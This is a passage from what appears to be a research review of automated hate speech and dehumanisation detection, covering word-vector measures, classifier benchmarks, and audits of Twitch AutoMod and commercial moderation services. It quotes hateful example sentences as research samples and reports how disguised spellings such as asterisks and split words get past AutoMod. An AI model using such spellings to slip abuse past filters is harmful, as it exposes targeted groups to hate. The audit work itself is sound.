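The explicit sentences contain a lexical cue, although "robots" is a weak one because most posts about robots are harmless. The implicit sentences contain only everyday words, and people may believe them without feeling hostile. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), participants often associated robots with behaviour that autistic people prefer, such as communicating by text.

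Researchers disagree about how dehumanisation relates to dislike. Assenmacher and colleagues say that subtle dehumanisation can occur without negative evaluation of the group, while other researchers count extreme negative evaluation as a component of dehumanisation. Dislike alone seems too broad a criterion, because a sentence like "I hate immigrants" expresses strong hatred without denying that immigrants are human.

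### Measuring dehumanisation with word vectors

*A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) was the first large computational study of dehumanising language. It examined how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015.

The researchers used word2vec, a program that gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way. They trained a model for each year, averaged the vectors for "gay" and "gays", and did the same for "homosexual" and "homosexuals". They then measured four components of dehumanisation.

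| Component | Measure |
|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | Average pleasantness of the 500 words nearest the group's name, using people's ratings of 20,000 words |
| Denial of agency | Average dominance of the same 500 words, where "powerful" scores high and "frail" scores low |
| Moral disgust | Similarity between the group's name and the average vector of words such as "sin" and "pervert" |
| Vermin metaphor | Similarity between the group's name and the average vector of words such as "vermin", "rats" and "cockroaches" |

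The researchers acknowledge that the second measure, dominance, is only a proxy for agency, because dominance means power over others and agency means control over oneself. They therefore also used a list of verbs that imply more or less agency. Someone who "searched" for a thing has more agency than someone who "waited" for it. Another verb list helped them measure negative evaluation by scoring the people in a sentence separately. "A violently attacked B" is an unpleasant sentence, but the writer probably sympathises with B.

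"Homosexual" scored worse than "gay" on all four components. Over the thirty years, the words near "gay" became more positive, and "gay" moved away from disgust and vermin. The words near "homosexual" became slightly more negative, and after 2000 "homosexual" moved closer to disgust. By 2015 the nearest words to "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", while those nearest "homosexual" included "bestiality", "pedophilia" and "adultery".

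The newspaper's style rules may explain part of this difference. By 2013 it restricted "homosexual" to references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and to quotations and paraphrases. The word would then appear more often beside talk of sex, and when opponents were quoted or paraphrased, even if no journalist's attitude had changed. But Mendelsohn and colleagues cite separate evidence that the choice of word matters, a 2012 survey in which people showed less support for "homosexual rights" than for "gay and lesbian rights".

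The vectors also do not show who holds an attitude. No writer in the newspaper directly compared LGBTQ people to vermin, and the only three paragraphs that mentioned the comparison criticised it. The words near "gay" were unusually negative in 1999, after the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student, because the newspaper was reporting violence against gay people.

These problems are tolerable when comparing two words across thirty years of articles, but they are much more serious when a moderator is judging one post. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025) adapted the four components to single posts, half of which were dehumanising. Each component classified posts correctly between 48% and 55% of the time, which is about chance. A rule that required all four components flagged roughly three of 1,812 posts, judging by the published scores.

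### Keywords against a trained classifier

*A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) provides an early baseline for judging individual passages. Two people labelled each of 918 passages from film subtitles and political forums. The researchers compared a fine-tuned version of HateBERT, a BERT model trained on abusive text, with a simple rule based on keywords and the average pleasantness of a passage's words.

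| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and pleasantness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned HateBERT | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The keyword rule found three-quarters of the dehumanising passages, but about three-quarters of the passages it flagged were not dehumanising. This is unsurprising, since its keywords included "American", "black" and "gross" as well as "vermin" and "parasite". About two-thirds of the passages HateBERT flagged were dehumanising, but it missed almost half of all dehumanising passages. Keywords are therefore a reasonable way to collect candidate passages, but they don't reliably show which ones are dehumanising.

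Even the rule's recall is probably too high. Engelmann and colleagues used the same keywords to find the passages, so text that dehumanises people without those words had little chance of entering the test. HateBERT's scores are also uncertain. They trained it on 90% of the passages, and if they tested it only on the remainder, the scores are based on about 92 examples.

The labels cover more than Haslam's definition does. A passage counted as dehumanising if it contained any of five patterns, including negative evaluation of a group, which accounted for 29% of the passages that both annotators labelled dehumanising. The target also didn't have to be a protected group. One passage that the researchers credit HateBERT with finding compares ending a relationship to "pulling off a bloodsucking leech", which isn't hate speech. Another version of HateBERT, trained to detect hate speech, found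 only 18% of the dehumanising passages, but some of its apparent misses may be correct under a hate speech rule.

### Telling dehumanisation from other hate

Saffari and colleagues tested four language models on 906 posts labelled as dehumanising in an earlier dataset. In the harder of two tests, they mixed these with 906 posts labelled as other kinds of hate, mostly derogation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 78% accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini and two models with 7 billion parameters, from Mistral and Qwen, never reached 70%.

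Claude's results depended heavily on the question. The table shows its errors in the harder test, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Prompt and what counts as a flag | Dehumanising posts found | Other hateful posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, yes or no | 97% | 88% |
| Five examples, "blatant" only | 92% | 35% |
| Five examples, "blatant" or "subtle" | 98% | 91% |

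When asked simply whether a post was dehumanising, Claude called nearly all hateful posts dehumanising. The number fell sharply when Claude could also label a post "subtle" and the researchers did not count those posts as dehumanising.

Much of this improvement may come from matching the dataset's definition of dehumanisation, which mainly covers calling people things like leeches, cockroaches or rats. The dataset classes "I absolutely hate hearing [group] talk, they sound so silly" as derogation, but a reader who follows Haslam could say it denies people intelligence. When Claude calls such a post subtly dehumanising, it may be consistently applying a broader definition.

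Confusing dehumanisation with other hate speech matters if dehumanisation carries a heavier penalty or if researchers want to track it as a warning of violence, but it makes no difference to a platform that removes all hate speech. Saffari and colleagues also found that the errors differed by target group. The models often mistook other hate against gay men, Chinese people and transgender people for dehumanisation, and they missed dehumanisation of refugees, immigrants and South Asians.

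In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), Qwen3 14B received the same definitions as the human annotators. It detected dehumanisation with a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.71, so more than a quarter of its flags were wrong. This is about as good as Claude's best run in the harder test, although the posts were different. Assenmacher and colleagues had people annotate 16,000 English and German candidate posts, including implicit and mechanistic examples. Models fine-tuned on these posts beat language models that received only instructions or a few examples.

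### One rating among ten

When a model and a person answer differently, a yes-or-no test cannot show whether they disagree about the post or about what "dehumanising" means. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separate these two kinds of disagreement using Rasch measurement, a statistical method from educational testing. They asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to rate comments that people had already rated on the same ten items. The items range from sentiment and respect through insult and dehumanisation to violence and genocide, with a separate question about hate speech.

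For each rating, the method models the odds that a rater chooses one answer, such as "strongly agree", over the answer just below it:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

Here *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how much hatefulness the item requires, *α* is the rater's general reluctance to give hateful ratings, and *τ*ₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer *k*. If *α* rises by 1, the odds of the more hateful answer fall by a factor of about 2.7. Sachdeva and Boudol took *θ* and *δ* from the human ratings and estimated *α* for each model. They also added a term for each model-item pair to find items on which a model departed from its usual level of reluctance.

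All nine models were more likely than the median person to rate comments as hateful. They were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to flag dehumanisation, violence or genocide than their other ratings would predict. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models.

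Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read severe items literally but apply the label "hate speech" to any negative language near a mention of an identity. This fits the example of telling someone to learn a language, though the models' answer may be the better one. The remark is hostile, but it doesn't compare the person to anything or clearly deny them a human trait. People may have used "dehumanising" to mean "degrading".

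This result seems to contradict Claude's tendency to overuse the dehumanisation label in the test by Saffari and colleagues. However, the two studies used different models and different human standards. The earlier dataset applies the label mostly to comparisons with vermin and the like, whereas ordinary survey respondents apply it more loosely. A model whose threshold fell between these standards would appear to overuse the label in one study and underuse it in the other.

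The models also used the five answers inconsistently on this item, so the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" means little. They still agreed with each other more than people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 compared with 0.55), so a platform that checked only agreement between models would miss this inconsistency.

### Hard cases

**Affection and praise.** A father who posts "My little monkeys are finally asleep" is expressing affection, not denying his children's humanity. Assenmacher and colleagues give the examples of a man who is "strong like a lion" and an athlete called a machine. To judge whether an animal word is dehumanising, a moderator needs to know the target and the trait the comparison suggests. If a stranger posted the sentence about monkeys under a photograph of black children, it would probably be racist.

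The noun "illegals" defines people by their legal status, and many readers find it demeaning. It does not liken them to anything or imply that they lack reason or feeling, so it is closer to a derogatory label than to either of Haslam's forms of dehumanisation. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, use it as a search term for tweets about immigration but do not count it among their seven dehumanising metaphors.

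**Diseases.** "Fascism is a cancer" attacks an ideology, while "Muslims are a cancer" likens people to a disease. "Islam is a cancer" is harder to judge because the writer names a religion but may mean its followers. A good test would use the same metaphor and change only the target, since a model that reacts only to the word "cancer" would treat all three sentences alike.

Assenmacher and colleagues quote Donald Trump saying of immigrants that "they're not humans, they're animals". A system that reacted only to the words would flag both the speech and their paper. Engelmann and colleagues labelled reported insults separately from direct ones, and did not count retelling an incident as dehumanisation.

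Mendelsohn and Budak used GPT-4o and sentence vectors to score 400,000 tweets about immigration for metaphors. Many high-scoring tweets by liberals used dehumanising metaphors to defend immigrants. Some quoted politicians' talk of "rats" and an "infestation" to condemn it, and another protested that the authorities "cage them like animals". These scores are correct as measures of metaphor, but a platform that used them to detect hate would remove defences of immigrants.

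The two researchers argue that even sympathetic writers may reinforce the metaphors they use, and say the effect of quoting them is an open question. The researchers also count as metaphorical phrases so common that people barely notice the metaphor, such as "waves of immigration". Readers disagree about these phrases, and agreement among the annotators of 1,600 tweets was low (alpha = 0.32). GPT-4o's scores matched human judgement better when the annotators agreed. The AUC was 0.73 when a tweet counted as metaphorical if 30% of its annotators said so, and 0.87 when the threshold was 80%.

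### What policies leave undefined

Llama Guard 3's definition of hate mentions dehumanising people but does not explain what that involves, so the model has to rely on its training. Comparing a group to cockroaches clearly qualifies, but claiming that a group feels less grief might or might not.

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, used AI agents to draft a more detailed specification of hateful rhetoric for evaluating AI systems. It defines dehumanisation, together with demonisation, as "comparing a group to animals, disease, or existential threats". This definition is easier to apply, but it omits comparisons to machines and every implicit form of dehumanisation. Some implicit cases, such as "Refugees are childish in their decision making", would still violate the specification under its separate heading for negative stereotypes.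 An expert reviewer gave the specification one out of five for clarity, the same score as a version the researchers had adapted from an existing human-written definition.

Neither wording specifies whether the writer has to endorse the comparison, a condition that would separate propaganda from a report about it. A policy author could add that condition, list denying that people have feelings or reason as a violation, and give an example of each. Sachdeva and Boudol's models seem to interpret "dehumanizes" literally, and without these additions, a model that does the same would apply a narrower rule than many people expect.

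## Evidence that single words decide the outcome

A system that misses polite hostility and flags friendly swearing seems to judge words instead of meaning, but it could make the same mistakes for other reasons. Insinuations contain no slurs, but they are also harder to understand than open attacks. Reclaimed slurs divide human readers too. The argument that single words decide the outcome therefore needs three premises:

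1. Errors sort by lexical cue. The hateful texts that a system misses mostly lack slurs, obscenities and similar cues, while the harmless texts that it flags mostly contain them.
2. Changing only the cue changes the verdict.
3. The change in meaning does not justify the change in verdict.

Comparing a system's verdicts on two texts that differ by a single word rules out other differences, such as topic or difficulty. But a changed verdict proves little by itself, because one word can determine whether a text is hateful. Any competent system should change its verdict when "love" is replaced with "hate" in "I love immigrants".

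### Measuring word dependence

Word dependence is the degree to which a verdict changes when a lexical cue changes and the correct label does not. To measure it, researchers need pairs of texts that differ only in the cue and deserve the same label. Let *xᵢ* be the version of text *i* with the cue and *yᵢ* the version without it, and let *f* be 1 if the system flags a text and 0 if it does not. Over *n* pairs, word dependence is

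*D* = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*xᵢ*) − *f*(*yᵢ*)]

*D* is the flag rate with the cue minus the flag rate without it. If a system flags 40 of 100 harmless sentences that contain an obscenity, and 5 of them when the obscenity is removed, *D* is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

Researchers should report results for harmless and hateful pairs separately. A high value means that the cue causes false positives if the pairs are harmless, and that the system misses hate when the cue is absent if they are hateful. A value of 0 does not always mean that the system works well, because a system that flags everything also scores 0. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out too, so researchers should also count how many pairs received two different verdicts. They should choose the pairs without knowing the system's verdicts on them.

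Ye and colleagues came close to measuring this for obscenities by masking or adding them in HateCheck's sentences. Most of the evidence on slurs and identity terms comes from two audits of commercial systems.

### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat. Streamers can switch on AutoMod, a machine learning tool that holds suspicious messages for a moderator to review. It has separate hate filters for disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender. Each filter can be turned off or set to one of four levels of strictness.

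In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025. They used channels with no other viewers so that nobody would see the abuse. One bot posted messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held. The test used more than 107,000 comments from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), ToxiGen, the Implicit Hate Corpus and DynaHate. DynaHate contains about 41,000 texts that annotators wrote over four rounds to fool hate speech classifiers. The table gives the results with all four filters at maximum strictness.

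| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

The researchers counted an SBIC post as hateful only if all its annotators had found it offensive, so borderline posts do not explain the low figure for that dataset. On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages equally often, so its flags did not distinguish between them. Stricter settings hardly helped. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall rose from 5.3% at the most lenient active setting to 6.4% at the strictest.

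#### Swear words in the errors

Shukla and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to check misclassified messages for swear words. It found none in 89.8% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed. On DynaHate, it found swear words in about 73% of the harmless messages that AutoMod flagged.

Both figures fit the idea that AutoMod relies on swearing, but neither has a baseline. If 90% of the hateful messages contained no swear words, a system that ignored swearing would produce the same 90% among its misses. The baseline was probably high, because about half of the misses, judging by the sizes of the datasets, came from ToxiGen, which has almost no profanity or slurs. A better test would compare AutoMod's recall on hateful messages with and without swear words. Shukla and colleagues also describe all the misses without profanity as implicit hate, although some may have been explicit.

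#### Adding slurs to missed messages

The researchers then took 110 hateful SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod caught all 110 edited posts. One was a joke claiming that black people are fast "because all the slow ones are in jail", which is racist with or without the slur. The edit therefore did not change the correct label, and AutoMod's mistake was missing the original.

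Word dependence on these posts is 1, the highest possible value. But the researchers chose posts that AutoMod had missed, so the flag rate without a slur had to be zero. In a random sample of SBIC's hateful posts, AutoMod would have caught about 19% before any edit, so word dependence could have been at most 0.81. Adding a slur was enough to get the chosen posts caught, but the experiment does not measure what share of AutoMod's decisions depend on slurs.

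Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AutoMod's results were stable. When the researchers sent 100 hateful posts, it blocked 35. When they sent the same posts again, mixed with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. This also suggests that AutoMod evaluates each message independently of the rest of the chat.

It is less clear which part of Twitch's moderation caught the edited posts. During the audit, some messages disappeared without reaching the chat or AutoMod's queue. Most contained particular slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch applies a site-wide word list before messages reach AutoMod. That list may have caught some of the 110 posts. Because a word list matches words by design, those catches would not be evidence about AutoMod's model.

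The list seems to protect some groups much more than others. With the filter for race and religion off, the list accounted for 37% of the hate against black people that Twitch stopped, but only 6% of the hate against Jews and 9% of the hate against Muslims. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the list removed only 0.18% of hateful posts when every filter was off.

#### Harmless uses and disguised spellings

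Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise prohibited words when the writer clearly means them as empowering or affectionate. To test this exception, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that they did not consider slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences containing them. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its medium setting and 98.5% at its strictest. One of the sentences was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way".

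These rates apply to 20 hand-picked phrases, not to harmless messages in general. ToxiGen's harmless statements are also about minority groups, and AutoMod flagged only 2% of them, so naming a group does not usually trigger a flag. The researchers could have measured the effect of each phrase by replacing it with a milder one in the same sentences.

Disguised spellings provide further evidence. GPT-4o wrote sentences around 50 sensitive phrases, spelled normally and in six altered ways. AutoMod flagged every sentence with normal spelling, but only 42% with spellings that sounded the same, 22% when spaces broke up a word, and 4% when asterisks replaced some of its letters. Most readers would still recognise the words. For a few common terms, including the n-word, AutoMod caught every disguise except reversed letters.

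#### Language models on the same messages

General language models could recognise most of the hateful messages. Shukla and colleagues gave seven models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, Twitch's guidelines and a sample of 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24%. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.34 for AutoMod.

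A system that flagged everything in this balanced sample would have an F1 score of 0.67, so the weakest model's score is not impressive. But the best model caught 78% of the hate, and its scores imply that it flagged only about a fifth of the harmless messages, not many more than AutoMod. AutoMod's low recall is therefore a weakness of AutoMod, not an unavoidable result of judging messages by their text. The researchers did not repeat the slur experiment on the language models, so the comparison does not show how much those models depend on slurs.

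### Error rates of five commercial services

AutoMod works only on Twitch, but any website can send its comments to a commercial moderation service. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective.

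They used four datasets, classing ToxiGen and SBIC as implicit and Civil Comments and HateXplain as explicit. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of hateful or toxic texts missed, followed by the percentage of harmless texts flagged.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 / 7 | 25 / 13 | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 |
| Google | 36 / 39 | 22 / 50 | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 |
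| Microsoft | 64 / 16 | 42 / 32 | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 |
| OpenAI | 33 / 6 | 53 / 9 | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 |
| Perspective | 75 / 1 | 55 / 22 | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 |

OpenAI's 33% on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. The paper also reports 70.3% accuracy for the service on this dataset, half of which is toxic. With 6% of the harmless statements flagged, that accuracy implies that the service missed about 54% of the toxic ones.

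Every service missed a larger share of hateful texts in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one. Every service also flagged harmless texts most often in HateXplain, whose creators searched for posts containing hateful terms, so its harmless posts are unusually likely to contain them. A system that relied on such terms would make both kinds of error. But the datasets also differ in length, source and labelling, and some of HateXplain's labels are doubtful.

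The choice of threshold also matters. Perspective scored 75% of ToxiGen's toxic statements below the cut-off and so missed them, but its AUC of 0.83 means that it usually scored toxic statements above harmless ones. It evidently detected much of the hostility even without slurs.

### Swapping identity terms

Hartmann and colleagues next tested whether identity terms alone changed the scores. They prepared 34 pairs of terms, each matching a word for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They swapped these terms in 25,738 short template sentences and in 9,190 posts from HateXplain, then subtracted the score of the version with the marginalised group's term from the score of the version with the dominant group's term. A negative result means the version with the marginalised group's term scored higher.

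LGBTQ terms had the largest effects, raising scores in every service. "Gay" had an average difference of −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service scored harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews noticeably higher than the same sentences about Christians. The effects for women and black people were small, and terms for Latino people usually scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the differences were generally larger in harmless text, since a hateful sentence may already score close to the maximum without the identity term.

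These score differences change verdicts only for texts near the threshold. The method also cannot detect bias that both terms share. Averaged over the five services, "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, so the comparison suggests no bias against black people. But "Being Male is fun" scored only 0.18. The words "black" and "white" may both have raised the score, and swapping one for the other would hide that. Comparing each sentence with one that names no group, such as "Being tall is fun", would show the full effect.

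Most of the template swaps preserve the correct label. For example, "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great" are equally harmless. The HateXplain swaps are less reliable. One post claims that Jews run the government, and replacing "Jews" with "Christians" removes an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a system would be right to give the edited post a lower score. This problem matters less for the main finding, because the clearest differences were in harmless sentences.

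Swapping one slur for another can also change a score. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), the research on LGBTQ slurs that Cohen described, compared texts that differed only in the slur and found that the models' average harm scores varied from slur to slur. Some of this variation may be justified, because some slurs are much worse than others, but a harmless use should remain harmless whichever slur it contains.

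#### Google's false positives

Google's results show how hard it can be to trace errors to a single word. The service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews, although only 200 were toxic, and a very large share of harmless statements about disabled people. It also often flagged harmless texts about Muslims, so the researchers were surprised that the swaps showed no large bias against them. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" triggered those flags.

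Another possible explanation is that Google's service scores topics as well as abuse. Its categories include "religion and belief", "health" and "finance". For each dataset, the researchers selected the best-fitting categories and used the highest score among them. If the selected categories included topics, a harmless statement about Jews could count as flagged simply because it concerned religion. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would then make little difference. The word that contributed most to Google's false positives on HateXplain was "tax", which is easier to explain as a sign of a topic than of hate.

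### Shapley values

"Tax" came from a third experiment, in which the researchers used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a text's score. SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory, which divide the result of a joint effort among its participants. Here, the participants are the words and the result is the score.

Suppose a post consists of a slur and context showing that the writer is reporting someone else's abuse. A service scores the post 0.05 with both parts hidden, 0.70 with only the slur visible, 0.02 with only the context visible and 0.60 with both visible. The slur's contribution depends on whether it is revealed before or after the context, so the method averages its contribution over the two orders.

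| Order | Added by the slur | Added by the context |
|---|---|---|
| Slur first | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 |
| Context first | 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 | 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.615 | −0.065 |

The two values add up to 0.55, the difference between the full score of 0.60 and the starting score of 0.05. The context lowered the score slightly, but not below a threshold of 0.5.

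Real posts contain many more parts. Twenty words can be shown or hidden in 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, so SHAP estimates the values from only some of them. Even so, this experiment required more than a million queries. Hartmann and colleagues limited it to misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain and hid words by replacing them with a mask.

In the false positives, identity terms were often among the most influential words. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the top five were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Identity terms made up 26 of the 50 most influential words for Google's service. Slurs and insults also appeared, including the n-word for OpenAI and Perspective and "loser" for Microsoft and Perspective. In the false negatives, pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" helped keep scores low.

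One of Amazon's false positives began "Jews are the most discriminated religious group in the United States" and then cited a survey. "Jews" and "discriminated" raised the score, while "reporting" lowered it. Another sentence rejected the belief that gay people are especially prone to mental illness. The words "no evidence" lowered its score, but not enough to cancel the effect of "lesbians" and "gay".

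A large Shapley value does not prove that a system used a word wrongly. In "I hate gay people", "gay" should contribute a lot, because without it the sentence attacks no protected group. Since the researchers analysed only errors, we also can't tell how often the same words helped the services make correct decisions. Some of the lists are based on very few texts. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, or fewer than 50, which may be why its top five words include "are".

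### Hand-coded causes of error

Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and assigned each error a cause. The table shows the main causes of false positives as percentages of each service's sample.

| Cause | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless profanity | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Harmless use of a slur | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
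| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Actually hateful, according to the coders | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |

In these services, profanity explained only 2% to 6% of the false positives, while slurs explained 5% to 23%, even without counting reclaimed ones, and neutral mentions of a group explained 6% to 27%. However, ToxiGen contains hardly any profanity, so the small figure does not show that the services handled swearing well. A forum whose users swear constantly might see many more of these errors.

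The four causes linked directly to particular words (profanity, slurs, reclaimed slurs and neutral mentions of a group) together account for 27% to 50% of false positives, with Google's share the lowest and Microsoft's the highest. Particular words may also have triggered some of the other errors, since counter-speech often quotes slurs, and descriptions of racism have to name its victims.

The coders could see each word's Shapley value, so their coding is not independent evidence that words caused the errors. For example, they assigned an error to "neutral mention of a group" if the group's name was the only word that had raised the score. The two coders agreed fairly well on the texts they both coded (Cohen's kappa was about 0.6), but this figure excludes texts that either coder marked "unsure".

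The coders attributed 19% to 28% of the misses to implicit hate and another 15% to 22% to hateful statements that resembled descriptions or political opinions. In 8% to 15%, the writer had named the group in an unusual way, for instance with an altered slur. These misses are good evidence that the service depends on particular words, since the post may be openly hostile and the service fails only because it does not recognise a word. The coders judged 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not to be hateful at all.

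### How well the argument holds up

The claim that errors depend on the presence of particular words is plausible for all six systems, but both audits test it only loosely, by comparing whole datasets. The REACT results on swearing are more direct evidence because they give separate figures for hateful and harmless sentences with and without profanity.

There is strong evidence that a slur alone can change Twitch's moderation decision, though Twitch may simply be matching the slur against a word list. Identity terms changed the commercial services' average scores, but we cannot tell from those averages how many decisions changed.

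Not every edit changes a sentence's meaning enough to justify a new verdict. Adding a slur to a racist joke does not, yet Twitch stops the joke only when it contains one. Nor does changing the subject of a harmless sentence from straight people to gay people, which raises its score. The argument for keeping the same verdict is weaker for reclaimed slurs, because the correct verdict can depend on who is speaking.

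The companies may also have changed their systems since these tests. Hartmann and colleagues tested the five services in 2024, and the AutoMod audit ended in January 2025.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides more recent evidence about identity terms. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested the language models DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on 421 HateCheck templates (325 hateful and 96 harmless) that exist in identical form for seven groups. For each group, they compared a model's error rate with its average for the other six on the same templates. This is close to the measure of word dependence, with the cue replaced by another group's name.

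All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. GLM's apparent bias against black people came partly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group, but 8 of its 13 errors on sentences about black people involved reclaimed slurs. On templates that were identical for every group, its false positive rate for black people was 3.6 percentage points above its average for the other groups (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the other differences in false positives were also closer to zero on these templates.

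The clearest remaining effect was that models missed more hate against women. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The sentence about women could be read as criticism of one person, but Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can't be read that way. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

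Changing the group's name altered Hy4's verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates, DeepSeek's on 6.2%, GLM's on 2.2% and MiniMax's on 0.9%.

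## Errors that slurs and profanity do not explain

Slurs and obscenities can change a system's decision, but they do not necessarily cause most of its errors. Systems also flag harmless comments that contain no offensive words, and they miss some hateful sentences only when the target is a particular group. Researchers have tried to explain these errors by studying which topics models associate with abuse and what models classify as hate speech.

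### Harmless comments without offensive terms

Wang and colleagues tested how far offensive terms explain why language models flag harmless comments. From Civil Comments, SBIC and IsHate (a set of posts from several platforms), they collected comments that annotators had not marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the comments by whether they contained an insult, slur or obscenity, and asked other models whether each comment was toxic.

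On Civil Comments, all eleven models had a higher false positive rate for comments with offensive terms. But only 1,381 of the 30,000 harmless comments in the sample contained such a term. GPT-4o flagged 674 of these (49%) and 1,589 of the other 28,619 (6%). Harmless comments with an offensive term were almost nine times as likely to be flagged, but 70% of GPT-4o's false positives had no such term, because far more of the harmless comments lacked one.

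The table shows GPT-4o's results on all three datasets when it answered "yes" or "no". The percentages come from the paper's counts.

| Dataset | Harmless comments with offensive terms | Flagged, with terms | Flagged, without terms | False positives without terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 24% | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | 22% | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 5% | 49% | 6% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues say that roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive terms, but the share depends on the dataset and on the question GPT-4o was asked. When GPT-4o rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and the researchers counted only ratings of 4 or 5 as flags, the share ranged from 15% on IsHate to 52% on Civil Comments.

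As a rough estimate from the same counts, if GPT-4o had flagged comments with offensive terms only as often as comments without them, its false positives would have fallen by 26% on Civil Comments, 46% on SBIC and 66% on IsHate. These figures probably overstate the effect of the words themselves, since people who insult each other also tend to write angrier comments.

IsHate's annotators looked for hate speech, while GPT-4o had to judge toxicity, so a personal insult that GPT-4o correctly called toxic could still count as a false positive.

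Some of the errors on comments without offensive terms may not be real errors either. GPT-4 Turbo flagged "Silence would suit you better", a politely worded insult that annotators had not flagged. A comment without offensive terms can also contain a word that triggers a flag, because the researchers did not count identity terms such as "gay" as offensive.

### The effect of a political setting

Wang and colleagues next looked for topics that might make models more likely to flag a comment. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B to describe who might have written each comment and in what situation. The comments were all shorter than ten words and contained no offensive terms. For "doubtful any brain damage will be noticeable", GPT-4 Turbo described a viewer joking about an accident on a television show.

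The researchers represented each topic, comment and imagined situation as a vector, then calculated how much closer the situation was to the topic than the comment was:

gap = cos(topic, situation) − cos(topic, comment)

For each topic, the analysis subtracted the share of comments with a negative gap from the share with a positive one. It then compared the results for wrongly flagged comments with those for comments that the model had correctly passed. Debate, conspiracy and politics were generally more prominent in the situations that models imagined for the wrongly flagged comments. Racial topics showed much smaller differences.

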